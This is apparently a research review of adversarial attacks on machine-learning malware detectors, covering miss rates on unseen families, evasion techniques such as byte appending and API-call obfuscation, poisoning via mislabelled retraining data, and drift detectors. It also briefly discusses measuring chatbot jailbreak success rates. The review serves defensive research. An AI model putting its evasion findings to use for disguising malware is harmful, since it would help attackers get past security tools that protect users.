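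Even with the usual definition, which files are attacked depends on the detector. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) compared programs that generate altered malware. One used a classifier that flagged far more of the original files than another classifier did, so the program attempted more alterations and produced a large number of samples. For novel malware, the attacked files are those the detector caught without having trained on their family. They may be the members that most resemble known malware, or borderline cases that a small change would get past the detector. The attack success rate on them could therefore be higher or lower than on known malware, and researchers have to measure it.

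An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many tries it gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine attack success rates for AI chatbots, where an attack succeeds if the chatbot complies with a harmful request. They discuss a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, and the second had one. If each response independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

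Malware attacks have a similar setting, the number of times the attacker may query the detector. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) attacked several Android detectors, and their success rate against one of them rose from 66% with 10 queries to 85% with 40. If an attacker gets 40 queries per novel file but only 10 per known file, novelty will probably seem to help evasion even if it doesn't.

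### What a decisive study needs

Researchers should hold out whole malware families, including relatives under other names, and not just individual files. They should split harmless software with similar care. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* assigns all versions of a program to the same part of the data, so that the detector isn't tested on one version of a harmless program after training on another. Otherwise the false-positive rate may look too low.

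The false-positive rate has to be the same throughout, for example 1%. Removing a family from the training data changes the detector's scores, and so does retraining it. Researchers should therefore reset the threshold for each trained detector, using harmless files that appear in neither the training nor the test data, and keep that threshold fixed during the attack. If the false-positive rate varied, a detector could seem to handle novel malware well just because it flags more of everything.

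The altered programs also have to work. Scano and colleagues found that researchers often check only that an altered app installs or starts. When they tested an earlier Android attack, only 28 of 50 altered apps behaved like the originals. Allowing for this cut the attack's success rate against one detector from 84% to an estimated 48%. They also re-examined the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues described earlier. The original code built only 4 of 100 altered apps for one detector and none for the other. After they repaired the code, all the apps installed, but none of the 50 they tested ran properly until they repaired it again.

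Malware doesn't always behave the same way twice, so some differences in behaviour between the original and altered versions come from chance and not from damage done by the attack. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on behavioural detectors, therefore ran each version five times.

A further group of files, with a trivial change not meant to evade detection, would help to isolate the attack's own effect. Any altered Android app needs a new digital signature, and Scano and colleagues measured the effect of re-signing alone. On average, 27% of the scanners on VirusTotal flagged the original apps, 22% flagged the re-signed ones and 13% flagged the attacked ones, so re-signing accounted for more than a third of the drop. For one family, Joker, it accounted for 9 of the 15 scanners that stopped flagging the apps. If novel malware were more sensitive to trivial changes than known malware, researchers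 who didn't use this control would wrongly attribute the difference to the attack.

The unit of analysis should be the malware family. EMBER2024's test set contains 2,709 files from 75 families that are absent from the training data and have at least ten files each. Joyce and colleagues use these files to simulate newly emerging families. Files from one family tend to share code, so a detector that misses one file may well miss most of the others. The sample size for a claim about new families in general is therefore closer to 75 than to 2,709.

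Large families can also dominate the result. Suppose a detector misses all 910 files of one family and catches all ten files of each of nine others. It has missed 91% of the files but only 10% of the families. Both numbers may be useful, but the second is a better guide to what will happen when another new family appears. Researchers should calculate the attack's effect within each family, average those effects, and estimate the uncertainty from how much they vary between families.

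Finally, researchers need to train each detector several times. Training usually involves random choices, such as a neural network's starting values, which can greatly affect how well the detector catches malware unlike anything in the training data. Zaro's study of network intrusion detectors, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), found that one model caught 88% of an unseen attack family in one training run and none of it in four others. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* reports single runs and acknowledges that they cannot show this variation. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends repeated trials and a statistical test suited to the data. It also recommends measuring the size of the effect, because with enough repetitions even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. More training runs don't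 make up for testing on too few malware families, though, because the results still cover only those families.

### Testing carry-over

Testing the carry-over claim requires a different procedure from testing the other two, where the attacker can adapt each altered file to the detector's responses. Researchers have to choose the alteration using only known families, then apply it unchanged to unseen ones. This differs from the transfer attacks described earlier, in which an attacker prepares files against one detector and uses them on another. If a study changed both the detector and the malware family, researchers couldn't tell which change had weakened the attack.

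Some earlier work has studied fixed alterations. Ling and colleagues describe universal adversarial perturbations, which apply the same change to many inputs. One group searched for a short sequence of file changes that would let any malicious Windows program evade a given detector with high probability. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) tested sets of changes that had worked on several samples, and most of the defended detectors resisted them. But success on several samples doesn't show that an alteration works on unseen families, since the samples may all be known malware.

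A carry-over test also needs evidence that the fixed alteration works on new files from known families. If it fails on those files, its failure on unseen families is not evidence about the effect of novelty.

### Results that would support or refute each claim

Before running the study, researchers should choose the smallest increase in the chance of evasion that would matter in practice. The table uses 2 percentage points as an example. All increases are relative to files with only a trivial change. The 95% confidence intervals are based on variation between malware families and training runs.

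| Claim | Supporting result | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| Higher miss rate | The whole interval for the increase on unseen families is above 2 points | The whole interval is below 2 points |
| Larger effect | The increase on unseen families exceeds the increase on known families by more than 2 points across the whole interval | The whole interval for this difference is below 2 points |
| Carry-over | A fixed alteration chosen on known families raises misses on unseen families by more than 2 points across the whole interval | The alteration works on fresh files from known families, but the whole interval for unseen families is below 2 points |

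An interval from 12 to 28 points would support the higher-miss-rate claim, and one from −1 to 1 would refute it. An interval from −5 to 20 would do neither, although a paper might report it as "no significant effect". Inconclusive results are more likely for the larger-effect claim, because testing it involves the uncertainty in four miss rates instead of two. Walter and Belo note that clinical trials are often too small to detect interactions.

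One working attack is enough to show that attacks can raise the miss rate on novel malware for the detector and malware families studied. A refuting result covers only the attacks the researchers tried, with the knowledge and number of queries they allowed, so a stronger attack might still succeed. The exception is a detector that already misses almost all novel malware. For example, if it catches only 1%, no attack can raise its miss rate by more than 1 percentage point.

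## How often is novel malware missed without an attack on the model?

A detector's baseline miss rate, meaning its miss rate without an attack, limits how much an attack can add. Published baseline rates for new malware range from about 5% to 64%. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers defined "new" and how long they left the detector without retraining.

### The next twelve weeks

Joyce and colleagues trained the EMBER2024 detector on a year of files ending on 21 September 2024. It caught 94.48% of the malware from the next 12 weeks at a false-positive rate of 1%, so its baseline miss rate was about 5.5%.

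This figure describes recent malware in general and is a poor guide to how often new families are missed. The 2,709 files from the 75 unseen families make up less than 1% of the malicious test files. Even if the detector had missed all of them, they would account for only about 16% of its misses. The rest must come from families in the training data, from very small new families or from files with no family name.

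Joyce and colleagues also ran a test with the 2,709 files as the only malware, alongside all the harmless test files. For this test they published the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), but not a detection rate. PR AUC averages precision, the share of flagged files that really are malicious, over all possible detection rates. A perfect detector scores 1. The detector scored 0.8992 on the unseen families and 0.9971 on the full test set. They conclude that performance "clearly degrades" on novel families.

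They may well be right, but part of the drop in PR AUC comes from malware being rarer, which lowers PR AUC even if the malware is no harder to detect. On the full test set, a detection rate of 94.48% and a false-positive rate of 1% give a precision of about 99%. With the same rates but only 2,709 malicious files, the detector would correctly flag about 2,560 files and wrongly flag 3,030, for a precision of 46%.

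### Files that every antivirus product missed at first

Joyce and colleagues call EMBER2024's 6,315 initially undetected files the challenge set. When they combined these with the same harmless files, the detector's PR AUC was 0.5722, compared with 0.8992 for unseen families. The comparison is fair because the harmless files are identical and the challenge set has more malware, which should, if anything, raise its PR AUC. So the initially undetected files were harder for this detector than the unseen families.

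Another measure, ROC AUC, is the chance that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random harmless one. It does not depend on how common malware is. It was 99.7% for the ordinary test set and 95.4% for the challenge set, so the detector ranked such pairs wrongly about 15 times as often on the challenge set.

A file may get past some 70 antivirus products because it belongs to a family that nobody has analysed. Its author may instead have repacked a well-known program until scanners stopped flagging it, in which case the file is evasive but its family is old. Or someone may have written a new program and also taken care to hide it. Joyce and colleagues call all of these files evasive, but a lack of early detections isn't enough to tell which of the three cases applies.

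The challenge set also does not measure how often a detector misses novel malware in general, because its files were chosen because other detectors failed on them. Some of those detectors use machine learning too, so another learned detector is unlikely to do well on these files.

### Holding out whole families

*VOLTRON* comes closer to measuring a miss rate for unseen malware families. Its detector represents each Android app as a graph of the sensitive system functions it calls and their order. A neural network compares this graph with those of 30 harmless apps, and the detector flags the app if the average similarity is too low. The researchers trained the detector on 164 malware families and tested it on 5,229 malicious apps from 54 other families. With no attack on the model, it missed 4.8% of these apps, at a false-positive rate of 2.72%.

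That result depended heavily on which families they held out. When they divided all the families into five groups and held out each group in turn, the miss rate ranged from 6% to 34%. It averaged about 15%, three times the headline figure, at a false-positive rate of 3.9%.

The detector did worst on a group made up of a single large family, Airpush/StopSMS, which analysts usually class as adware. It missed about a third of this family despite having trained on all 217 others. MaMaDroid, an older detector run for comparison, missed 52% of the family but only 9% of the apps in another group, so the high miss rates probably had more to do with the family than with either detector.

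In the test with the 95.20% detection rate, the detector missed every sample of seven of the 54 malware families, or 13%. Each of the seven had only a few samples, so missing them barely lowered the overall rate.

It is unclear how much of this is due to novelty, because *VOLTRON* gives no matching detection rate for families in the training data. Some families might be nearly as hard to detect even after training on them. When the researchers added 30 malicious apps from the test families to the harmless apps used for comparison, the detection rate rose only from 95.20% to 95.24%. But this is weak evidence, because they didn't retrain the network on those apps.

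### Why some unseen families get through

A detector can flag an unseen family that shares enough features with older malware. The most direct cause of shared features is reused source code, as with Citadel and the other offshoots of Zeus. Malware authors also share packers, which are tools that compress or encrypt a program's code. Joyce and colleagues note that packed malware often fails to parse correctly, and their feature list has 88 entries for the resulting errors and warnings. A detector could flag a new family from these errors and warnings alone, without information about what the program does once unpacked.

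Similar behaviour can help as well. New ransomware still has to encrypt files, and it may call the same system functions as old ransomware.

*FARM* (2026) provides some evidence for the role of shared code. Its system sorts malware into families and sets aside samples that seem to fit none of them. The paper reports that the system set aside 84% of samples from unseen families overall, but only 20% of those from a family called Vobfus. Vobfus often installs other malware, including Fareit and Zbot, which were both in the training data. This resemblance makes a new family harder to recognize as new, but it probably helps an ordinary malware detector, which should flag a file that looks like Zbot.

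Other new families look like harmless software. *VOLTRON* places four of its seven completely missed families in a grey area between malicious and benign, so some of these misses are disagreements about what counts as malware. One of the four, PDAspy, is a commercial monitoring app that logs calls, text messages and location. A parent might install it openly or a stalker might install it secretly, and a detector that examines only the code cannot tell these uses apart.

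A new family can also behave like known malware but have no visible overlap with it. *VOLTRON* tested this kind of problem by applying several general methods of hiding code to its apps. Renaming parts of the code lowered the detection rate only to 91%, but encrypting the text inside the apps lowered it to 60%. Calling system functions indirectly, so that the calls no longer appeared in the graph, lowered it to 5%. A family written this way for other reasons, such as to hinder human analysts, might get through even if no one had targeted the detector.

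### A suspiciously easy dataset

Leave-one-family-out tests on computer memory give much lower error rates. In *SHAP-Guided Feature Refinement for Robust and Interpretable Malware Detection in Memory Forensics*, Nti and Nyarko-Boateng (2025) held out one malware family at a time from CIC-MalMem-2022, a dataset of features from snapshots of Windows memory. Models built from decision trees generalised best to the missing family.

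In *EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026), two tree-based models had an average F1 score of about 0.999 across held-out malware families, and neither scored below 0.987 on any family. Three neural networks did worse, scoring 0.855 to 0.874 on their hardest family. F1 reflects false alarms as well as misses, so these scores can't be converted directly into miss rates, but the tree models' miss rate must have been very low.

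In *Detecting new obfuscated malware variants*, Madamidola, Ngobigha and Ez-zizi (2024) trained 15 models, each on a different one of the 15 malware families in a dataset. The model they selected, trained on a spyware family called Transponder, used only five features and detected the other 14 families, which range from spyware to ransomware, with an accuracy above 99.8%. Perhaps the families look alike in memory, or perhaps the malicious and harmless memory snapshots differ for a reason unrelated to malware, such as how they were collected. In the second case, the result would not show that new malware is this easy to catch.

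*When Benign Is Unverified* (2026), an audit of the dataset, found that the harmless records contain no information about the computer or session they came from, which makes the second explanation hard to check. It also found that 19 of the 2,887 malicious programs are listed under two families. Holding out one of a program's two families would leave that program in the training data under the other, but so few duplicates can explain only a little of the success.

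### Years without retraining

The usual rules for time-split tests come from *TESSERACT* (2019), in which Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues tried to remove experimental bias from research on Android malware. Every training file has to be older than every test file. Malicious and harmless test files have to come from the same period, since otherwise a detector could score well by distinguishing old software from new. The test should also contain a realistic share of malware. *TESSERACT* used about nine harmless apps for every malicious one, with data from 2014 to 2016.

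Later datasets cover much longer periods. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 for *LAMDA*, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. They trained four common kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested the models on apps from later years without retraining. The table gives the results for LightGBM, the decision-tree method that Joyce and colleagues also used.

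| Test period | Baseline miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 and December 2014 | 1.74% | 2.69% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.51% | 1.85% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.10% | 1.30% |

The other three models missed 52% to 56% in the middle period and 64% to 70% in the last. The first row makes the detector look somewhat better than it is, because the training data included most of 2014, so it could learn from apps newer than the December 2013 test files. This breaks the first *TESSERACT* rule but doesn't affect the other rows.

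F1 scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered in 2019–2022 and dropped again from 2023 to 2024. The false-positive rate also fell, so the detector was flagging a smaller share of both malicious and harmless apps. A lower threshold would have caught some of the missed malware without exceeding the original false-positive rate. It could not have fully restored the detector's performance, because the chance that a malicious app scored higher than a harmless one had dropped from over 99% to 78%.

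Haque and colleagues repeated the test on an older Android collection, APIGraph, and found a different pattern. LightGBM trained on 2012 apps missed 22% of malware from 2013, 48% from 2014, and a slightly lower 45% from 2015–2018. Detectors evidently don't become outdated at a standard rate.

One might expect a detector to last longer if it used behaviour, on the theory that malware changes its appearance more readily than what it does. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, were able to test this because they had three kinds of features for each of 858,859 Android apps. They trained on 2013 apps only. These are the F1 scores for LightGBM, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

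| Features | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Behaviour in a sandbox | 85.2 | 34.7 | 25.3 |
| Graph of function calls | 91.5 | 32.6 | 29.8 |
| Best combination | 92.6 | 39.7 | 47.9 |

Behavioural features held up no better over time than static ones. Combining features helped in the last period, but Kamol and colleagues picked the best combination separately for each period, which favours the combined results. They published F1 scores, not miss rates. F1 depends on the share of malware in the test, so the scores could differ with *TESSERACT*'s proportion of malware.

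Few people would knowingly rely on a detector that hadn't been updated for ten years. Kamol and colleagues also tested an existing method that retrains a detector every month on up to 400 newly labelled apps. With static features, its F1 score was 87.0 for 2016–2017 and 70.5 for 2018–2025. The method uses a different model, so retraining may not explain all of the improvement, but the 64% miss rate from *LAMDA* is clearly a poor estimate for a regularly updated detector.

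### Why the tests give such different answers

Some published results are too optimistic because the researchers split their data at random. This usually puts variants of one program in both the training and test data, so a detector can pass the test by recognising near-copies. The memory dataset is an extreme case, since it contains up to ten snapshots of each malicious program. *When Benign Is Unverified* found that, after a random split into five parts, 99.9% of the malicious test records had another snapshot of the same program in the training data.

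A random split also lets the detector train on files newer than the ones it has to classify. Bai and colleagues measured the effect of this on models that identify an Android sample's malware family, a related but separate task. Even for families in the training data, the models did substantially worse on later samples than in a random five-part test, so changes within known families were enough to worsen their performance.

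Time-split tests avoid both problems but contain little malware from new families, at least over short periods. In one such test, with training files from 2024 and test files from 2025, *PhantomCall* found that 72–74% of the test families were already in the training data, and that these families supplied 95–97% of the test samples with a family name. A detector could miss every sample from the new families and still have a good overall detection rate.

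Over longer periods, time-split tests combine the effects of new families, changes in old families and changes in harmless software. Kamol and colleagues found that the call graphs of harmless apps changed even more than those of malware. In *LAMDA*'s data, roughly 40% of the malicious apps have no family name, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from new families.

Held-out-family tests better isolate the effect of a family being absent from the training data. But they probably underestimate how often a detector misses a family that appears after training, because the held-out malware usually dates from the same years as the training data.

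*VOLTRON* reports both kinds of test on one detector. When trained on apps up to 2020 and tested on apps from 2021 and 2022, the detector caught 85% of the malware, the same as its average in the five-group test on unseen families. However, its false-positive rate was 20%, compared with 3.9% in the five-group test. Raising the threshold for flagging an app to bring false positives back down would have made the detector miss more malware. The test on newer apps used only 400 malicious and 400 harmless apps, and some of the malware may have come from old families.

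For a regularly retrained detector with a false-positive rate of 3–4%, a miss rate of 5–15% on new families seems a reasonable first guess. The miss rate would be higher at the 1% false-positive rate common in research, and it would be close to 100% for some individual families. EMBER2024's 75 unseen families would provide a better estimate, because they are absent from the training data and more recent than it. Joyce and colleagues have released the data and their trained models, so anyone could calculate the detection rate for those families at a 1% false-positive rate.

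## Do attacks work on malware the detector has never seen?

Attacks probably work on malware the detector has never seen, but nobody seems to have tested this directly on malware files. Searches of recent preprints found studies that attack familiar malware, studies that test detectors on whole families left out of training, and studies that attack malware newer than the training data. They found none that leaves a family out of training and then measures how often an attack gets it past the detector, although one may exist elsewhere.

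A study of network traffic has a similar design. Zaro retrained intrusion detectors on harmless traffic and five of six families of network attack, reset the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate, and measured how well the detectors caught the omitted family. Zaro compared this with how well they caught known families that had been altered to evade them, but did not test altered versions of unseen families. The evidence for malware files is even less direct, and most of it treats malware from a later date as novel.

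### A detector retrained every month

Li and colleagues' 2026 study of nine detectors comes closest to answering this question. They used Windows malware from MalwareBazaar, a public repository, for every month from March to December 2024 except June. Each month had 1,080 to 1,618 malicious files from 81 to 126 families, and 27% to 50% of a month's families had not appeared in the month before.

Li and colleagues' basic detector, AdvDA, is designed to cope with drift, the change over time that makes a trained detector less accurate. It turns each file into an image, which a neural network classifies. Its training data combines older files, whose malware dates from March to May, with 500 labelled files from a recent month. The researchers tested each version on the following month's files, for five pairs of months. For example, the version updated with July's files was tested on August's malware.

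Training minimises the sum

L_old + λ₁ · L_recent + λ₂ · Ω.

The first two terms measure classification errors on older and recent files. Ω measures how well a second network can tell older files from recent ones, using the first network's internal representation. If the second network can't tell them apart, patterns learned from the older files are more likely to apply to the recent ones. The λs set how much each term counts.

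Li and colleagues tried two attacks. In the feature-level attack, the attacker has full access to the model and changes the image's pixels in whichever direction most increases the detector's error. Each pixel could change by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 in the weaker version and 8 in the stronger one. The program-level attack changes the program itself, rearranging how control passes between its parts in ways meant to preserve its behaviour. Here the attacker sees only the detector's score for each altered file.

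Without a defence, the feature-level attack succeeded every time, in every month and at both strengths. The program-level attack succeeded about 13% of the time, averaged over the five test months and false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Its success rate varied between months, with a standard deviation of almost 9 percentage points.

That 13% depends more on the detector than on the malware. When Li and colleagues used the same program-level attack and the same malware against MalConv, which reads a file's raw bytes, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. They suggest that small local changes to a program barely affect a network that has learned to recognise large-scale patterns in images.

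### How much of the malware was new?

A family counts as new in this study if it was absent from the preceding month, so it could still have been in the training data since March. The percentages are shares of families, not files. Li and colleagues published no separate attack results for the new families.

They attacked only malware that all nine detectors (AdvDA and eight defended versions of it) caught, which left 54 to 541 files for each combination of month and false-positive rate. They acknowledge that these were the files the detectors recognised most confidently, so few are likely to come from families very unlike the training data.

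The feature-level attack's 100% success rate can't be converted into a total miss rate, because the attack alters only images, not working programs.

A rough conversion is reasonable for the program-level attack. The undefended detector caught 70.3% of unaltered malware. If the attack worked on 12.9% of everything the detector caught, the total miss rate would be

1 − 0.703 × (1 − 0.129) ≈ 39%,

up from about 30% without the attack.

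This estimate assumes that the attacked files were typical of the detected ones, and they probably weren't. Li and colleagues attacked 623, 1,345 or 2,152 of the 6,906 malicious files in the five test months, depending on the false-positive rate, or about 20% on average. Roughly half of all the malware was therefore caught by the undefended detector but never attacked. The increase would be about 3 points instead of 9 if the attack had failed on all of those files, and about 53 if it had worked on all of them. The true figure is probably above 9, since files that a detector catches less confidently should be easier to disguise.

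### Defences and their cost

All eight defended versions used adversarial training, meaning they were trained on deliberately altered samples to resist similar alterations. The table gives average results for the undefended detector and four of the defended ones. The last column applies the same rough conversion to each.

| Altered samples used in training | Detection rate, no attack | Success of stronger feature-level attack | Success of program-level attack | Estimated total miss rate, program-level attack |
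|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% | 39% |
| Small feature changes, older and recent files | 66.6% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 43% |
| Larger feature changes, older and recent files | 57.5% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 48% |
| Program changes, recent malware only | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% | 34% |
| Program changes, older and recent malware | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% | 70% |

Training the detector on one kind of alteration gave it little or no protection against the other. Even within the feature-level attack, a detector trained on small changes remained vulnerable to larger ones.

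As mentioned earlier, the detector in the last row caught just 31% of unaltered malware. Each of its monthly updates also took 18.4 hours, compared with 0.24 hours for the undefended detector. Nearly all of the 18.4 hours went to attacking the older malware to produce training samples.

Li and colleagues think that this defence failed because program-level changes are specific to each program, so the detector learned little about newer malware from altered versions of older malware. A simpler explanation may be that the detector had no ordinary malware to learn from, because the altered samples replaced the unaltered malware in the training data. The version in the fourth row kept the older malware unaltered, and its detection rate barely fell. That version seems the best choice against the program-level attack, and each update takes 0.76 hours.

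### Some types of malware are easier to disguise

An attack's average success rate may be a poor guide to how well it would work on a new family. In *Not All Malware are Born Equally*, Mummaneni, Aryal and colleagues (2024) attacked MalConv with 12 types of Windows malware. A type, such as ransomware or adware, is a broader category than a family, although they use the two words interchangeably. MalConv detected 8,107 of their 13,971 malicious files, and they ran their attacks on all 8,107.

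The attacks added bytes at the end of the file, in unused gaps inside it, or both. The most successful attack used both and got 45% of the files MalConv had originally detected past it. Because MalConv had already missed 42% of the original files, its total miss rate under this attack was about 68%. The paper does not give a false-positive rate for MalConv's threshold, so the 68% figure is hard to compare with results for other detectors.

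The success rate of this attack ranged from 25% for ransomware to 93% for adware and spyware. Mummaneni and colleagues attribute much of the variation to file structure, especially how much unused space each type has, but judging from their own figures, something else seems to matter more. The right-hand column below covers only files with no unused space, where the attack could only add bytes at the end.

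| Type | Files attacked | Attack success rate | Success rate, files with no unused space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adware | 509 | 93% | 97% |
| Downloader | 466 | 58% | 48% |
| Trojan | 1,002 | 51% | 49% |
| Virus | 2,027 | 44% | 33% |
| Worm | 2,753 | 37% | 32% |
| Dropper | 899 | 27% | 19% |

The types differ as much in that column as they do overall. MalConv may have given some types scores only just above the threshold, so that a small change was enough to bring them below it, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't report the original scores by type. A new adware family may be much easier to disguise than a new ransomware family, but the paper doesn't break the types down into families, so the results don't show how much families of the same type differ.

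*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* provides many more altered files in two sets, one labelled with 17 families and the other with 14 types. The attacks mainly targeted EMBER, a 2018 predecessor of the EMBER2024 detector. Five programs, one of them in two configurations, altered the files in each set, and the dataset keeps one altered version of each file, generally one with a low EMBER score. Nobody checked that the altered files still worked.

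Of the files that EMBER originally detected, 98.4% evaded it in the family set and 92.2% in the type set. The paper gives no rates for individual families or types, but others could calculate them from the published data.

In the family set, EMBER missed 57.9% of files before the attack and 92.5% after it. In the type set, it missed 26.2% before and 93.5% after. The family set had the higher attack success rate but the smaller increase in misses, 35 percentage points compared with 67, because EMBER had already missed most of its files before the attack.

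Some alterations also made EMBER detect files it had previously missed. This happened to 3,001 files in the family set, about 12% of those it had missed, but only 218 in the type set. Nearly all of these came from a generator that targeted a different detector and had no information about whether EMBER had missed the originals.

### Is unfamiliar malware easier to disguise?

There is some evidence that attacks succeed more often on malware newer than the detector's training data. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that attack success against Android detectors rose from 70% on malware from the training year to 95% on malware from three years later. However, the detectors missed about 95% of this newest malware without any attack, so attacks could add at most about 5 percentage points to the share that got through. Outdated detectors may only narrowly recognise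 the few files they still catch, which would explain the high success rate.

Mummaneni and colleagues suggest the opposite, that attacks work better on files resembling the detector's training data. An earlier study had added many more bytes and achieved an evasion rate of about 70% on 400 files. They attribute its better result to test files that resembled the training data, which would give an attacker clearer signals about what to change. This is plausible for an attacker who can see inside the model, because the attack relies on how the model responds to small changes, and that response may be less informative for unfamiliar files. But they didn't test the idea, and the two studies also used different malware and added different numbers of bytes. In their own experiments, adding more bytes soon stopped helping, so the number of bytes may not fully explain the difference in results.

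In the dataset of altered files, EMBER detected 42.1% of the original files in the family set, while EMBER2024 detected 97.6%. The generators also had much less success against EMBER2024. Its newer training data may have included more files like these, which would make them harder to disguise. But EMBER2024 also uses more features than EMBER, which could explain both results.

A better comparison would use one kind of detector and vary only the training data. The dataset paper comes close in a separate experiment, which trained new classifiers on unaltered files from each set. The table shows the share of malicious files these classifiers missed. The altered files came from attacks on other detectors.

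| Training data | Same set, unaltered | Same set, altered | Other set, unaltered | Other set, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family set | 0.8% | 26.1% | 72.5% | Not reported |
| Type set | 2.5% | 72.9% | 12.3% | Not reported |

The classifier trained on the family set resisted attacks fairly well when tested on files from that set. The paper attributes its strong results on unaltered files to the set's many similar files from a small number of families. An altered file may therefore have resembled many files in the training data. The classifier trained and tested on the more varied type set missed almost three times as many altered files. This fits the idea that familiar malware is harder to disguise, but the two sets contain different files, and some may be easier to alter.

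Results for the empty column would help most. The classifier trained on the family set caught only 27.5% of unaltered files from the type set, so attacks could raise its miss rate there by at most 27.5 points, only slightly more than the 25-point increase on its own set. Anyone with the published files could run the missing test, but it wouldn't be a proper held-out-family test because the same families may appear in both sets.

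Altered malware that gets through can also poison later versions of a detector if someone labels it harmless before retraining. The dataset paper simulated this by adding mislabelled altered files to the family set's training data. When these files made up 0.5% of that data, the share of altered files that evaded the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary files hardly changed, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. Adding altered files with correct labels generally reduced evasion.

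### Would one alteration work on many families?

Whether an alteration that works on known malware would carry over to a new family depends partly on how the detector combines its features.

In a linear detector, a file's score is a weighted sum of its features, w · x. If an alteration changes the features by a fixed amount δ, the new score is

w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ.

The second term is the same for every file, whatever its family. If an alteration lowers one file's score by 2, making the same feature changes to any other file will also lower its score by 2. The altered file evades detection if its original score was less than 2 above the threshold. If a detector tends to give unseen families lower scores, a fixed alteration could succeed more often on them than on known families.

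A fixed alteration can succeed or fail against the toy detector from the start of this report, which scores files as 3A + B − C − 2D and flags any that score at least 2. Suppose an attacker gets a known family that starts at boot (A) past the detector by adding a short help text (D), then adds the same text to three new families.

| Malware | Original features | Score before | Score after | Result |
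|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known family | A | 3 | 1 | passes |
| New family with menus | A, C | 2 | 0 | passes |
| New family with a large data block | A, B | 4 | 2 | flagged |
| New family with help text and a large data block | A, B, D | 2 | 2 | flagged |

The third family starts with too high a score. The fourth already has help text, so adding more changes nothing.

A fixed alteration can fail in more ways against real detectors. In a set of decision trees, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so a change that lowers one file's score may raise another's. The same edit can also have different side effects in different programs, or be impossible in some. More than half of the files that Mummaneni and colleagues attacked (4,492 of 8,107) had no unused space, so an alteration that relied on filling such space could not work on them. The alteration may also have to get past a drift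 detector, a separate tool that flags files unlike the training data. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against these tools.

Reused alterations have mostly failed to fool detectors in tests. *StratDef* (2022) tested 1,541 altered files from one malware collection and 2,217 from another, all made with sets of changes that had worked on several files. They hardly affected most of the detectors, and the paper's proposed defence mostly stayed above 90% accuracy. Most of the defended detectors in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* also resisted reused alterations, but two remained vulnerable.

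Neither study tested whether the changes carry over from one malware family to another. In both, the researchers picked out files with exactly the same changes from the altered files they already had. In the study of moving-target defences, the altered files came from an attack on a substitute model, so the change of detector may explain some of the failures.

The defences that Li and colleagues tested provide a little indirect evidence. When they trained their detector on small feature changes to recent files only, the weaker feature-level attack still succeeded 28.6% of the time. Adding similar changes to older files cut this to 3.2%, so older and newer malware apparently shared some weaknesses. A feature-level change found on older malware might therefore work on newer malware too, at least in theory. There is much less reason to expect this of program-level changes, because altering the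 older malware as well reduced attack success only from 5.1% to 3.2%.

An attacker could instead reuse a method that chooses changes to suit each file. McFadden and colleagues trained a program against a substitute detector, then used it to select changes for each new file. This is more flexible than making the same changes to every file, but the attacker still has to submit the new malware to the target detector to see whether it gets through.

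## Can an attacker defeat the safeguards meant for unfamiliar files?

Defenders have two safeguards for files unlike anything in a malware classifier's training data. A drift detector can flag these files for a person to inspect, and developers can retrain the classifier on them once someone has labelled them. *Trident* (2026) describes periodic labelling and retraining as the predominant remedy for drift, though an expensive one because it needs experts to label the files. These safeguards make an attacker's job harder, since new malware may have to fool both the drift detector and the classifier. But retraining also gives an attacker a chance to influence later versions of both.

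### How drift detectors measure unfamiliarity

A classifier can have high confidence even on very unfamiliar files, so CADE and Transcendent, two drift detectors used for malware, separately compare each new file with the training data.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the features from that list. Training minimises the average of

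‖x − x̂‖² + λ[(1 − y)d² + y · max(0, m − d)²].

The first term is the reconstruction error, the gap between the original features x and their reconstruction x̂. The second term covers pairs of files a distance d apart in the compressed space. If both files belong to the same class (y = 0), any distance between them adds to the total. If they belong to different classes (y = 1), they add to it only when closer than m. Training therefore pulls each class into a tight cluster and pushes the clusters apart.

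For a new file, CADE measures the distance dᵢ to the centre of each class i. It compares this with d̃ᵢ, the median distance for that class's training files:

Aᵢ = |dᵢ − d̃ᵢ| / MADᵢ.

MADᵢ is the median amount by which the training files' distances differ from d̃ᵢ, multiplied by a constant. It makes the test more lenient for classes that are spread out. CADE flags a file if its score is above 3.5 for every class.

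Transcendent, which Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, developed from an earlier system, measures how typical a file is of the class the classifier has assigned to it. Every file gets a nonconformity score α, which is higher for less typical files. With a linear classifier, α can be minus the distance from the decision boundary, so that files just past the boundary count as the least typical. The file's credibility is then

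credibility = (files in the predicted class with α at least as high) / (all files in that class).

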